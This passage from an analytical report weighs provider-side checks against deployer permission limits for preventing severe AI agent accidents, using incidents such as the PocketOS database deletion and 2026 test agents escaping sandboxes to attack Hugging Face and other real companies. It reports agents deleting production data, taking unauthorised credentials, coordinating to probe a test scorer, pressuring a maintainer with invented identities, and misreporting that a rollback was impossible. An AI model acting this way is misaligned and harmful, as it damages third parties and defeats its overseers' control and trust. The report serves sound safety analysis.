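The legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe responded to Narayanan and Kapoor in May 2024. He thought they had made a number of important points and some incorrect ones. He argued that safety is sometimes a model property, meaning that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model itself, and other times on the surrounding system or the setting where people use it. He thought that choosing between these interventions takes skill and that blanket statements ruling out either kind are unhelpful.

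O'Keefe was defending work on the model, regardless of who hosts it, and his argument also applies to agents. Training can teach a model to check which database it is connected to before deleting anything, which would prevent some accidents even when the deployer has been careless with credentials. But this only partly supports the provider view, because a self-hosted copy has the same weights and so the same training.

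*Position* (2026), a paper on limiting what models can do, distinguishes controls on training data, changes to the model's weights or internal representations, and guardrails on inputs, outputs and actions after deployment. Each has typical ways of failing when used alone, so the paper recommends combining them. A downloaded model retains the effects of the first two but does not include the provider's guardrails. Self-hosting therefore removes one kind of protection and leaves the deployer to replace it. The paper is largely about people who deliberately try to get forbidden behaviour out of a model, so applying its argument to accidents is an extension. The argument still holds if the different controls miss different mistakes.

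### What the provider cannot see

The main objection to the provider view is that a provider often cannot tell a production database from a scratch copy. It may see the command DROP TABLE sessions but not the database's address, which is in a settings file the agent never opened. The table could hold yesterday's test data or every customer's login details.

If the check blocks all such commands, it will also stop harmless ones, such as the two deletions of temporary tables in Salomon and colleagues' field example. Developers who get enough false alarms tend to try to turn the check off, as the developers in that example had already done with their approval prompts.

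Defenders of the provider view can reply that a reviewer often needs only the user's request and the command to spot a mistake. If a user asks an agent to fix a failing test and the agent proposes to delete a storage volume, the reviewer can see the problem without knowing what is on the volume, because nothing in the request called for deleting it. OpenAI's monitoring looks for this kind of mismatch between instructions and actions. Newer Google models also attach a short explanation of intent to each proposed action, which a reviewer can compare with the request. However, the model writes that explanation itself, so if it has misunderstood the task, the explanation may contain the same misunderstanding.

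The provider can also often tell from the conversation which database the agent is working on. An agent that has just listed two million customer records is probably not working on a scratch copy. When the evidence is unclear, the provider can ask the user for confirmation instead of blocking the call, since the user may know which database it is. This interrupts the user again, and an inattentive user may approve the deletion anyway.

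The objection also leaves out the gaps in the deployer's own controls. A database's permission check uses the target and the identity behind the command, but it has no access to the user's request. A provider's check uses the request and the command, but sometimes lacks the target. The database will accept a deletion made with a valid credential even if it has nothing to do with the task, and the provider has the best chance of noticing this kind of deletion. Because the two checks use different information, their failures should overlap only partly, which keeps m low in the formula above, though how low has to be measured.

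A provider is least able to catch a mistake when the user did ask for a deletion and the agent chose the wrong target. In the earlier example of the old test accounts, the request and the command are both about removing accounts, and neither gives much sign that the search pattern also matches real customers. To find the error, someone would have to compare the pattern with the data, for instance by counting the matching rows first. The provider would see that count only if the agent ran it and sent back the result. A database rule that limits how many rows one command can delete could prevent most of the damage without using any information about what the user wanted.

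## What recorded accidents show about causes and severity

### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and vehicle tracking for car rental firms. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the accident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

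The agent was working on a routine task in the staging environment, where developers test changes before release. It ran into mismatched credentials and set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway. It found the API token it needed in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and didn't know that it also allowed every other operation in Railway's API, including deleting production volumes.

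The agent then sent a single request containing the token, the command volumeDelete and the volume's identifier. Railway's API did not ask for confirmation. The volume held the production database, and Railway kept the volume's backups in the same volume, so the request deleted both within nine seconds. When Crane asked the agent why, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. This explanation is plausible but weak evidence, since a model generates an account of its own actions as it generates any other text.

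PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy of its data. On the Saturday, the rental firms had no record of recent bookings as customers arrived to collect their cars. Crane helped the firms rebuild the records from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data.

Railway, which keeps separate off-site backups for disasters, did recover the data. Its employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab wrote in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the customer had all its data back. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) described the restoration as apparently complete, and Leib's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026) reported that Crane confirmed it. The lasting damage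 was therefore a few days of disruption, not three months of lost records. Some incident records describe the situation before the recovery. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), for example, lists "significant data loss".

Crane blamed both Cursor and Railway. PocketOS was using a top model with explicit safety rules, and Cursor had advertised guardrails against destructive commands. The agent broke the written rules anyway, so Crane argued that system prompts are advisory and that enforcement belongs in token systems and APIs. Crane thought Railway's failures were arguably worse because they affected every customer with production data there. Crane left the model's own responsibility for a later post.

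Abdelwahab blamed an agent whose interpretation of its task had drifted, a token with the widest possible access, and an old API route that deleted data immediately. Railway's dashboard already delayed the same deletion by 48 hours. He conceded that the company's process for creating tokens had not made the narrower options obvious. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery. According to Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026), by late June Cursor's documentation described its allowlists and automatic review of tool calls as best-effort guardrails, not hard security boundaries.

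### What would have changed the outcome

Several changes in permissions would have prevented the deletion. The agent could not have sent the request if Crane had kept the token where the agent could not read it, or if the agent's shell had lacked network access. A token valid only for domain changes would have failed when the agent tried to delete a volume.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether a narrower token was available. Crane wrote that nobody could limit a Railway token by operation, environment or resource, while Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to one workspace, one project or one environment within a project. Those limits might not have prevented the deletion, because PocketOS probably needed the domain token in production, and a token restricted to the production environment could still have deleted the production volume. Abdelwahab does not mention an ordinary token that can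 change domains but not delete volumes.

Other measures would have made the mistake much less damaging without preventing it. Railway has since extended its 48-hour delay to deletions through the API, which would have let PocketOS undo this one as soon as somebody noticed. Separate backups that PocketOS could restore itself would have shortened the outage. The off-site copies did limit the final loss, but only after days of uncertainty.

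One request did all the damage, so a provider's check would have had to work before the call ran, and suspending the account afterwards would have been useless. A check that read the conversation would have had good evidence that something was wrong: the task concerned staging, nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, and the token came from an unrelated file. The volume's identifier, a string of letters and digits, would not have shown that it belonged to production, but the user should be asked about an unrequested deletion even in staging. PocketOS is therefore a good example for the provider view, because a reviewer could have spotted the problem without knowing that the deployer had badly misjudged what the agent could reach.

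It is unknown whether a real check would have caught the call. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab mentions one, so it is unclear whether a check ran and missed the call or whether there was none. Companies other than the one serving the model could also run such a check. In Cursor's later default mode, according to documentation archived by Tech Dev Notes, approved calls run immediately, other shell commands run in a sandbox where possible, and a classifier reviews the rest as part of the scaffold.

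### Four other accidents

In July 2025 Replit's coding agent deleted a live database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, who had declared a code freeze and told the agent not to proceed without approval. According to Fortune (2025), the agent later admitted to running unauthorised commands. It also told Lemkin that a rollback would be impossible, but he tried one and recovered the data, as the technology blogger Jack Vanlightly recounts. Replit also provides a platform for running the software its agent writes, so it controlled both the agent and much of its environment, but this did not prevent the deletion.

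In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) tested whether this accident happened because the agent's development work used the same database as the live site. They built an offline copy in which running the software's tests wiped 1,206 production records, and a second copy that differed only in that the tests used a temporary database. Current models wiped the records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 sessions without it. Separate databases would thus have prevented this version of the accident whatever the agent did.

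Amazon's coding agent Kiro was linked to a December 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud business. According to press reports, the agent had deleted and recreated the environment it was working on. Amazon denied that AI was the cause and blamed misconfigured access controls, which it called user error. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has an interest in that explanation, but the two accounts are compatible. Misconfigured access controls can explain how the agent was able to delete the environment, even though the agent chose to do it. Wang and colleagues could not get any model to repeat the cloud version of the accident, partly because the public reports leave out the earlier part of the session.

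In September 2026 an agent deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds, or about 470 a second. If the pace was steady, a person who took half a minute to notice and stop the agent would have limited the loss to about 14,000 files. An automatic monitor that stopped it within two seconds would have limited the loss to fewer than 1,000, but a two-second response would have been too slow at PocketOS.

The law professor William Baude had a milder accident in November 2026, because he could recover notes from a version history that the agent could not reach. As at PocketOS and Replit, the final loss depended on whether a usable copy survived outside the agent's control. Who hosted the model did not affect that part of the outcome.

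### Five collections of incidents

Individual cases reach the news because they are unusual, so several groups have collected larger numbers of reports. Wang and colleagues used AI agents to search the web, then compared each report with the most detailed source they could find. They corrected 76 of 253 records and found 2 that conflicted with their sources. One of the 2 involved a headline blaming an AI agent for deleting a Swedish television season, which the broadcaster investigated and attributed to human error. Wang and colleagues excluded cases that were unverified, that the agent's own action had not caused, or that would require training a model to reproduce. This left 199 incidents from January 2025 to October 2026.

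Of the 199 cases, 72 involved harm in real use. The others were mostly attacks that researchers had demonstrated on products, along with problems that companies found in their own evaluations. Of the 72, 62 had no attacker. The most common harm was data loss (32 cases), followed by data disclosure and containment breaches (10 each). The most common causes were acting on the wrong target (23) and using authority that wasn't restricted by any confirmation or limit (21).

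*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) starts with 16,586 issues that users filed on GitHub about 13 coding models and tools. Three language models narrowed these to 789 candidates, and human annotators confirmed 547 safety failures in ordinary, non-malicious use. They rated 326 of the failures, about 60%, as high or critical severity and found data loss in 170. The agent carried out a destructive operation in 134 cases and bypassed an access control in 100.

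*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of file damage by AI agents and assesses the impact of 207. Among reports that showed whether the user could recover, 40% of cases were unrecoverable (23% were total losses and 17% partial). Another 31% were easy to repair, for instance from a project's version history, and 29% took substantial effort. In 42% of cases, the harm extended beyond the project the agent was working on to system files, personal documents or secrets, which shows that many of these agents could damage much more than their task involved.

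*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) compiles 487 records of events disclosed from 2022 to 2026. It separates real harm, which some party suffered, from harm that somebody only showed to be possible. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself acted, 81 (24%) involved real harm. That share depends heavily on which sources are included, and rises to 40% without the ten largest. The full registry also contains 92 safety failures with no attacker, 87 of which did real harm.

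Yan (2026), in *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, studied far fewer cases in more detail, reconstructing 30 episodes from public issues about Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. In 3 of them, the user had understood a technical control correctly, but it did not work. One developer had written 14 rules against dangerous commands and confirmed that Gemini CLI had loaded them, but the agent still twice deleted a branch (a separate line of work on the code). In 17 episodes, the control worked as built, but the user could not see what it covered. No user reported noticing the problem before the action began, and 16 noticed only after the damage.

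These 17 episodes suggest that users can't reliably tell from a settings page how severe an accident could be. A user may believe that a rule applies to every deletion when it applies only to deletions made through one tool. Zhong and colleagues found 77 reports in which agents used shell commands that bypassed the restrictions on their built-in file tools.

### Why the agents did harm

Wang and colleagues also rebuilt 96 of their incidents as 108 offline tests. Each test recreated the hazard identified as the cause in the incident report, and nearly all had a control version without it. Five current models caused harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% of sessions without it. Differences between the tests explained 75% of the variation in how often harm occurred, while differences between the models explained 2%.

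This result supports the permissions view that the environment limits how bad an accident can be. In this experiment, the environment also largely determined how often accidents happened. The 2% does not measure what providers add, because the experiment varied the model and the hazard but did not compare the same model on different hosts. The experiment also recorded only whether the reported harm occurred, and a test with 1,206 records cannot show how large the loss would be at a firm with 1,206,000.

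One finding is less favorable to the provider view. The harmful step in the transcripts usually served the user's task, which makes it harder for a reviewer to spot than an unrelated action like the one at PocketOS. Wang and colleagues reran 208 harmful steps, changing one element each time, and could identify a cause in 118. The most common cause was that the task had asked for the step or pressured the agent to take it. Running the tests after fixing a bug, for example, is what a careful programmer does, so a check that compared the command with the request would probably allow it.

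A provider's reviewer could instead look for signs of the hazard in the conversation. In 64 of 164 harmful sessions (39%) with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the agent had already read something that revealed the hazard, such as a list of files that were empty placeholders. The agent did not name the danger in any of the 164. A reviewer reading the same text could have caught up to 39% of these accidents this way, if it noticed what the agent had missed. In the other sessions, it would have had to recognise that the action was risky without seeing the specific hazard, or ask.

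In the tests, none of the five models caused harm when a simulated user had to approve actions and approved only what the task required. But GPT-5.6-luna finished only 7 of 27 tasks under this rule, compared with 94 of 234 without any defence. Real users are also less careful than the simulated one. Warnings after each tool output reduced harm too. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, a warning that named both the hazard and its consequence cut harm to 1 of 40 sessions, while one that stated only the hazard left it at 58%. The fuller warning helped the other four models less. Someone has to know about the hazard to write such a warning, and that knowledge was missing at PocketOS.

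### How the collections grade severity

No common scale exists, and a "severe" case in one collection may be minor in another.

| Collection | Measure of severity | What it records about the model |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Type of harm, such as data loss or disclosure | No label for model or host; reports seldom name the model |
| Al Hasan and Biswas | Five points, from trivial to immediate and irreversible | The model or tool whose issue tracker held the report |
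| Zhong and colleagues | Kind of operation, reach and recoverability, among others | The scaffold |
| Kumar and colleagues | Real harm or demonstrated harm | The vendor |
| Yan | Potential harm and documented harm, graded separately | The product |

Al Hasan and Biswas give five points to immediate, irreversible harm and four to severe harm that people can repair with extensive work. Their five-point examples include 3,000 lines of deleted code and $2,400 of wasted cloud spending. The PocketOS deletion would have scored five on the Saturday and perhaps four after Railway found the data. The top score also covers a very wide range of harm, since wasting $2,400 scores the same as permanently losing a company's only database. The finding that 60% of reported failures were high or critical is therefore weak evidence of how often agents cause enormous losses.

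Recoverability, as Zhong and colleagues use it, is closer to what a deployer wants to know, but it leaves out the size of the harm. One deleted family photo may be unrecoverable, even though losing it does less harm than a week of severe disruption at a hospital that then recovers its whole database.

*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) proposes grading the agent's actions instead of the resulting loss. The scale has seven levels, and a session receives the highest level any of its actions reaches. The examples here are invented.

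| Level | Definition | Example of an accident |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | No harmful effect | The agent declines to delete a folder |
| L1 | A control blocks a harmful attempt | The database rejects the agent's deletion |
| L2 | A reversible action affects only the user | The agent moves a file that the user can move back |
| L3 | An irreversible action affects only the user | The agent deletes the only copy of the user's notes |
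| L4 | The effect reaches another party, an external address or shared state | The agent emails the notes to the wrong person |
| L5 | The action expands someone's privileges | The agent gives a stranger standing access to a folder |
| L6 | A chain of completed harmful actions grows more severe | The agent deletes the notes, then emails other files to a stranger |

Privilege ranks above reach, and reach above reversibility, so a revocable grant of access counts as worse than the permanent destruction of the user's own files. This ordering makes sense for security, where access leads to further harm, but it can be wrong for accidents. The number of files lost also doesn't affect the score, so deleting one irreplaceable file and deleting 48,000 both score L3 if they belong to the user. The deletion at PocketOS affected other firms and would reach L4, but the agent had already taken a token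 that nobody gave it for the task. If that counts as expanding its privileges, the session scores L5, and would have done so even if the agent had used the token to delete an empty test volume.

Owiredu-Ashley built the scale for prompt injection tests, and its automatic scoring counts a harmful action only if it advances the attacker's stated goal. Accidents have no attacker, so this scoring would put them all at L0. Anyone adapting it to accidents would have to replace the attacker's goal with a record of what the user authorised.

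One defence marks outside text so that the model can distinguish it from instructions. On the older model GPT-4o mini, it lowered the share of successful attacks from 48% to 40%, while the number of sessions at L5 or L6 on the scale rose from one to three. Three sessions are too few to establish that the defence made severe outcomes more likely, but they illustrate why a lower failure rate does not guarantee lower severity.

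Yan's two grades, for potential harm and documented harm, come closest to separating the worst case from the actual loss. Potential harm is what the action could reasonably have led to when it ran, and documented harm is what the report shows. In the Gemini CLI episode, the deletion could have destroyed work that existed nowhere else, but a remote copy survived and the developer restored the branch. To reduce the influence of hindsight, Yan graded potential harm first, from a short description of the action. This grade still falls short of the worst case because it covers only one action the agent took, not everything the agent could have done.

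### Looking for accidents on self-hosted models

To compare hosting arrangements, a collection would need to record the model, its host, the agent's permissions and the size of the loss. None of the five collections lists the host among the facts it records. Kumar and colleagues included fields for tool privileges and financial loss, which are close to the two quantities in the permissions view, but left both out of their analysis because too few reports contained the information.

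Product names are a poor substitute for the missing field. Cursor, for example, is a scaffold that can use models from several developers. Reports disagree even about well-covered accidents. Tech.co's *An AI Agent Wiped an Entire Company Database* (2026) stated that Anthropic operates Cursor, while the AI Incident Database's *Cursor* page lists Cursor as the developer in the same accident. A reader of the first article could easily conclude that one company had built the scaffold, trained the model and served it.

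A clear case of a severe accident with a self-hosted open-weight model is hard to find. The PocketOS, Replit and Kiro accidents all involved models hosted by a company. One possible case in Wang and colleagues' collection involves an assistant built with OpenClaw, which runs on the user's own machine. The user had told the assistant to suggest deletions but not carry them out. When the conversation grew long, the assistant shortened its record of the conversation, lost that instruction, and deleted more than 200 emails. But OpenClaw can also use company-hosted models, and Wang and colleagues don't say which model the assistant used.

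The replications include open-weight models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash caused harm in 29% of sessions without an attacker, within the 20% to 31% range of the four closed models. With an attacker, its rate was 37%, the highest of the five. In 22 of its 49 harmful sessions, it acted even though a tool output had just shown the hazard. No single change that the researchers tried halved the harm. These figures are for the model itself, and a company hosting DeepSeek's weights would serve the same model.

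Older and smaller models made some mistakes that the current ones avoided. Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model small enough for modest hardware, repeated a $441,000 transfer from a digital wallet, which none of the five main models did. A deployer who self-hosts may only have enough computing power for such a model, and would then have more accidents because of the model itself rather than the loss of a provider's checks.

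### Why accidents on hosted models do not settle the question

The accidents at PocketOS and Replit are enough to refute a strong form of the provider view, on which a hosted model guarantees protection against severe accidents. They cannot show that hosting makes no difference. For either kind of hosting, the number of accidents on record is

recorded accidents = tasks × accident rate × share of accidents reported

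The collections show only the number on the left. As an invented example, suppose a collection contains 99 severe accidents on hosted models and 1 on a self-hosted model, and hosted models handle 95% of all agent tasks. If people report both kinds equally often, self-hosted agents have about a fifth of the severe accident rate of hosted ones. If people report self-hosted accidents only a tenth as often, self-hosted agents have nearly twice the rate. The real collections don't rule out either conclusion.

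Accidents with self-hosted models may well be reported less often. Zhong and colleagues gathered 290 reports, of which 205 came from GitHub issues and more than half involved Claude Code or Codex. A customer has a reason to complain to a vendor that can fix the product or refund the bill, while somebody who runs a downloaded model with a homemade scaffold has nobody to complain to and may be embarrassed by the mistake. Journalists also have less reason to cover an accident that doesn't involve a famous company. But people who run their own models may be unusually keen to write about them online, and firms using hosted models may keep their worst accidents secret.

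Differences in permissions make the comparison even harder. If businesses mainly give production access to agents with hosted models, while hobbyists run local models on spare machines, hosted agents will cause larger recorded losses even if providers' checks work well. Kumar and colleagues' figures on autonomy have a similar problem. Real harm occurred in 54% of the records about fully autonomous systems and 8% of those about assistants that needed approval, but most of the records about assistants were not reports of field events, so the gap cannot measure the effect of requiring approval.

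The collections also leave out accidents that a check prevented. If a provider blocks nine destructive calls and misses a tenth, only the tenth can become an incident report. When Wang and colleagues tested a sixth model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies in the hazardous version of 30 of the 108 tests, and the researchers had to exclude those from the model's results. Some of the 30 may have been attack scenarios, and an empty reply can also interrupt harmless work. But if an agent had met the same filter on a real job, it would have stopped, and no accident database would include the case.

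## Whether permission limits hold when agents find credentials or leave a sandbox

In the worked example, the firm cut its worst single loss from $500,000 to $5,000 by giving its agent a credential for a test copy of the database instead of production. The lower figure is right only if people at the firm leave the limit in place and the agent cannot get around it. Many users of coding agents loosen the agents' limits to save time, and in 2026 several agents reached systems that nobody had meant them to.

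### Limits that users loosen

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked users to approve actions such as shell commands. Users could avoid these prompts by writing an allow-rule, which approves a type of command in advance, or by starting a session in a mode that skips permission checks. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in June, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts off, and 49.5% of active command-line users had created a rule allowing shell commands. The share with such a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

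Most of these rules allowed more than they appeared to. Only 5% of users had allowed every shell command outright, but another 43% had allowed an interpreter such as Python, which runs whatever code the agent writes. Anthropic considers the two kinds of rule essentially equivalent. A developer who lets an agent run Python scripts without asking may not realise that the scripts can delete files or send data to another computer.

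Users approved 97% of the prompts they saw but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. They may read a description of a whole task more carefully than a single command, although a plan also gives them more to object to.

Turning off approval prompts makes the largest possible loss, W, more likely but no larger. It can also make a company's estimate of W wrong. A company that requires approval for every production command may believe that no agent can change production unsupervised, while some of its developers turn the prompts off in every session.

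The figures do not show how many of the sessions without permission prompts ran in isolated containers, where a mistake could do little damage. Anthropic also published them to explain why it was making an automatic check of actions the default, so it had a reason to stress the weaknesses of permission prompts.

All these users had a provider and still loosened their limits, but Anthropic could respond for many of them at once. Since 14 August, new sessions on individual and team plans use the action check, which ignores the broadest allow-rules, unless the user has chosen another default. Anthropic could make that change because it develops the scaffold, and a company whose scaffold runs self-hosted models could change its defaults too.

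### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had developed the models, served them and deployed the agents. It had told the agents to attack software, but only inside the test. The harm to Hugging Face was an accident, since neither OpenAI nor an outside attacker intended it.

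The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company meant to isolate the agents' sandboxes from the public internet and from its internal systems. The agents installed software through an internal package service called Artifactory instead of downloading it from the internet. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products to measure what the models could do without them.

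The isolation had failed before July. In May, agents in training runs found they could leave notes for each other in Artifactory, and by 26 May some had used a flaw in it to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity. On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over Artifactory, and the next day a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Staff traced the scanning to the ExploitGym run, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. The activity continued until Artifactory became unavailable on 4 July. OpenAI then took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the known vulnerable routes, and resumed its security evaluations on 7 July.

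On 8 July, agents reached the internet again through another previously unknown flaw in Artifactory. Two days later, one of them found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and shared them with the others. Between 11 and 13 July, agents combined exposed credentials with flaws in Hugging Face's systems. They ran code on 41 production workers, which are server processes that handle datasets for the site, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from access to a single worker to administrative access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours.

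Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity by test agents on OpenAI's own systems. Investigators connected that activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, a week after the break-in.

Three outside researchers who spent six days at OpenAI estimated that about 1,200 agents used an improvised message board in Artifactory and that about 700 of them joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, and they joined even though they recognised that the attack was out of scope.

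Many of these agents had tasks they could not complete. OpenAI found that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The longer OpenAI let agents work, the more likely they were to end up on the board. An ordinary deployer can create similar pressure without knowing it, for instance by asking an agent to fix a fault in a system the agent has no permission to change.

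Before the test, a list of everything one of these agents could damage would have included its container and perhaps the package service, but not another company's production servers. The list would also have treated each agent separately, but hundreds of agents pooled what they found, so an agent that could not have found a Hugging Face credential by itself could get one from the message board. The guarantee in *Bounded Agents* that a sub-agent's blast radius stays inside that of the agent above it does not help here, because it covers authority that agents delegate to each other, and nobody had granted these agents the credentials they found.

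### Tests that already had a route to the internet

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own security tests for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents among 141,006 runs, and the company later found a fourth. The prompts told the agents they had no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside company that builds such tests. The agents therefore did not have to break out of the test environment, and they got into real organisations' systems through basic weaknesses such as poor passwords.

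Claude Opus 4.7's fictional target shared its name with a real company. In four runs, the model attacked the real company, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. The model recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen outside systems ran the package, and Mythos 5 used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's systems.

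An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real. In the fourth incident, from January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after being unable to abort its task, according to Anthropic's later assessment.

Google's Gemini had a similar accident in May, during another of Irregular's tests. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reported that the model entered three companies' systems over an internet connection that Irregular had not intended. It guessed a password in one case and used credentials from a public repository in the other two. It stopped as soon as it identified the companies as real. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, wrote that it reportedly took no information.

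Raftari (2026) points out in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* that Gemini had already gained access by the time it stopped. Raftari adds that finding a credential does not give an agent the authority to use it. Raftari found no technical report from Google, so this account relies on company statements and journalism.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave its agents internet access to measure what they could do under the conditions a capable human attacker would have. It also switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, though none broke out of the sandbox. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press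 a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

AISI concluded that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. In those cases, a stranger's decision limited the loss, rather than the deployer's permissions.

Agents with ordinary tasks can also exploit a gap in someone else's system. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI SAFETY*, describe an Australian who asked an OpenClaw agent, running on Claude, whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and it removed the person at the front of the queue. The user asked it to undo this, but it could not restore the reservation. The harm was limited to one person's place in a gym class because this gap allowed little worse.

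### The model's effect and the host's effect

Accidents can turn out differently even when agents have similar access. In tests that were already online, one model broke in and stopped, while another with the same kind of open connection caused 15 outside systems to run malicious code. This is consistent with the view that permissions determine how severe an accident can be, since that view is only about the largest possible loss.

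However, these comparisons are weak evidence about particular models because the tasks differed and most of the incidents were single runs. In July, Anthropic was cautiously optimistic that its newest model had stopped. When it later reran that model from points in the transcript, the model continued the attack in most cases. Anthropic also withdrew its earlier explanation that the models had simply believed their instructions. It now thinks they tended to disregard or misread evidence that they were on the real internet.

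Better comparisons test several models in the same environment. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 AISI runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, and the other five models in none of 44. The runs were not fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. In Anthropic's simulation of its own incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time.

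Models also differ in what makes them stop. When Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Mythos 5 hardly changed its behaviour until the evidence that its target was real was unambiguous. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models. A deployer who relies on an agent to recognise a mistake and stop is therefore relying on behaviour that varies between models and between runs.

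At OpenAI the model also helped determine what was possible. A weaker model with the same permissions would probably have stayed in its sandbox, because getting out required finding flaws that nobody knew about. The earlier formula for the worst case should therefore include the model:

W = max L(s), taken over every s in R(P, M),

where M is the model and R(P, M) contains only the sequences of actions that this model is capable of completing with permissions P. A deployer who switches to a more capable model can raise W without changing a single credential.

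The host is still not part of this formula, because the same weights are equally good at getting out of a sandbox whether a provider or the deployer runs them. We can't tell from these incidents how much a provider's checks help, because none of them compares the same model with and without those checks. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had all switched off important safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, although OpenAI later found that its production safeguards would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. The tests therefore resemble self-hosting in that the model's training and the deployer's own limits had to prevent the harm with little help from a provider.

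Escapes give a monitor more time to notice them than most accidents do. The PocketOS deletion took one request, whereas OpenAI's agents were on the internet for three days before they first ran code at Hugging Face, and the runs in Anthropic's incidents each lasted between 10 and 34 hours. If a monitor had an independent 10% chance of noticing each step of a 20-step escape, it would miss the whole escape about 12% of the time. The chances are probably not independent, though, because a monitor that mistakes the first step for part of a test is likely to make the same mistake at the next.

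Someone also has to act on the alert. OpenAI's monitoring worked, but its staff misjudged the alert they received on 27 June and let the run continue. AISI's security team noticed unusual network traffic on 28 July and ended all the runs within an hour, but the unsanctioned activity had begun three days earlier. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the incidents had different causes but that the common failure was a lack of monitoring, which is too simple an account of what happened at OpenAI.

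The alerts on 27 June, 19 July and 28 July all came from security tools that monitored networks and accounts. A firm that hosts its own model can run such tools too. In the AISI case, the deployer detected the problem, not the models' developers.

### One destructive event in a hundred

The worked example can now include a limit that sometimes fails. The firm's agent still makes two destructive calls a year and still has a credential for the test copy only. Suppose that in one destructive event out of a hundred, the agent has found another credential that opens production. The expected yearly loss is then

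2 × (0.99 × $5,000 + 0.01 × $500,000) = $19,900,

compared with $10,000 if the limit always holds. The worst single loss returns to $500,000. The firm should expect one such accident about every fifty years, which is little comfort if it could not survive one.

If f is the share of destructive events that reach production through a found credential, the expected yearly loss is $10,000 + f × $990,000. The firm can reduce f by finding and deleting old keys, but f also depends on the model. If a more persistent model found a working credential in 5% of destructive events, the expected loss would rise to $59,500, even if the firm had granted no new permissions.

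A permission limit that sometimes fails is not much different from an action check. The firm could also expect one production accident in fifty years if it gave the agent production access and relied on a check that stops 99% of destructive calls. The case for permissions over checks depended heavily on certainty, which a limit that sometimes fails cannot provide.

Combining permission limits with a provider's check helps if they fail on different calls. If the check blocks nine out of ten destructive calls, including those made with a found credential, the expected loss falls from $19,900 to $1,990. The firm then has a production accident about once every 500 years, but the worst single loss is still $500,000.

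A deletion delay reduces the worst-case loss more. If restoration costs $20,000, as before, the expected yearly loss falls to $10,300 and the worst single loss falls to $20,000, unless the credential the agent finds also lets it erase the data permanently.

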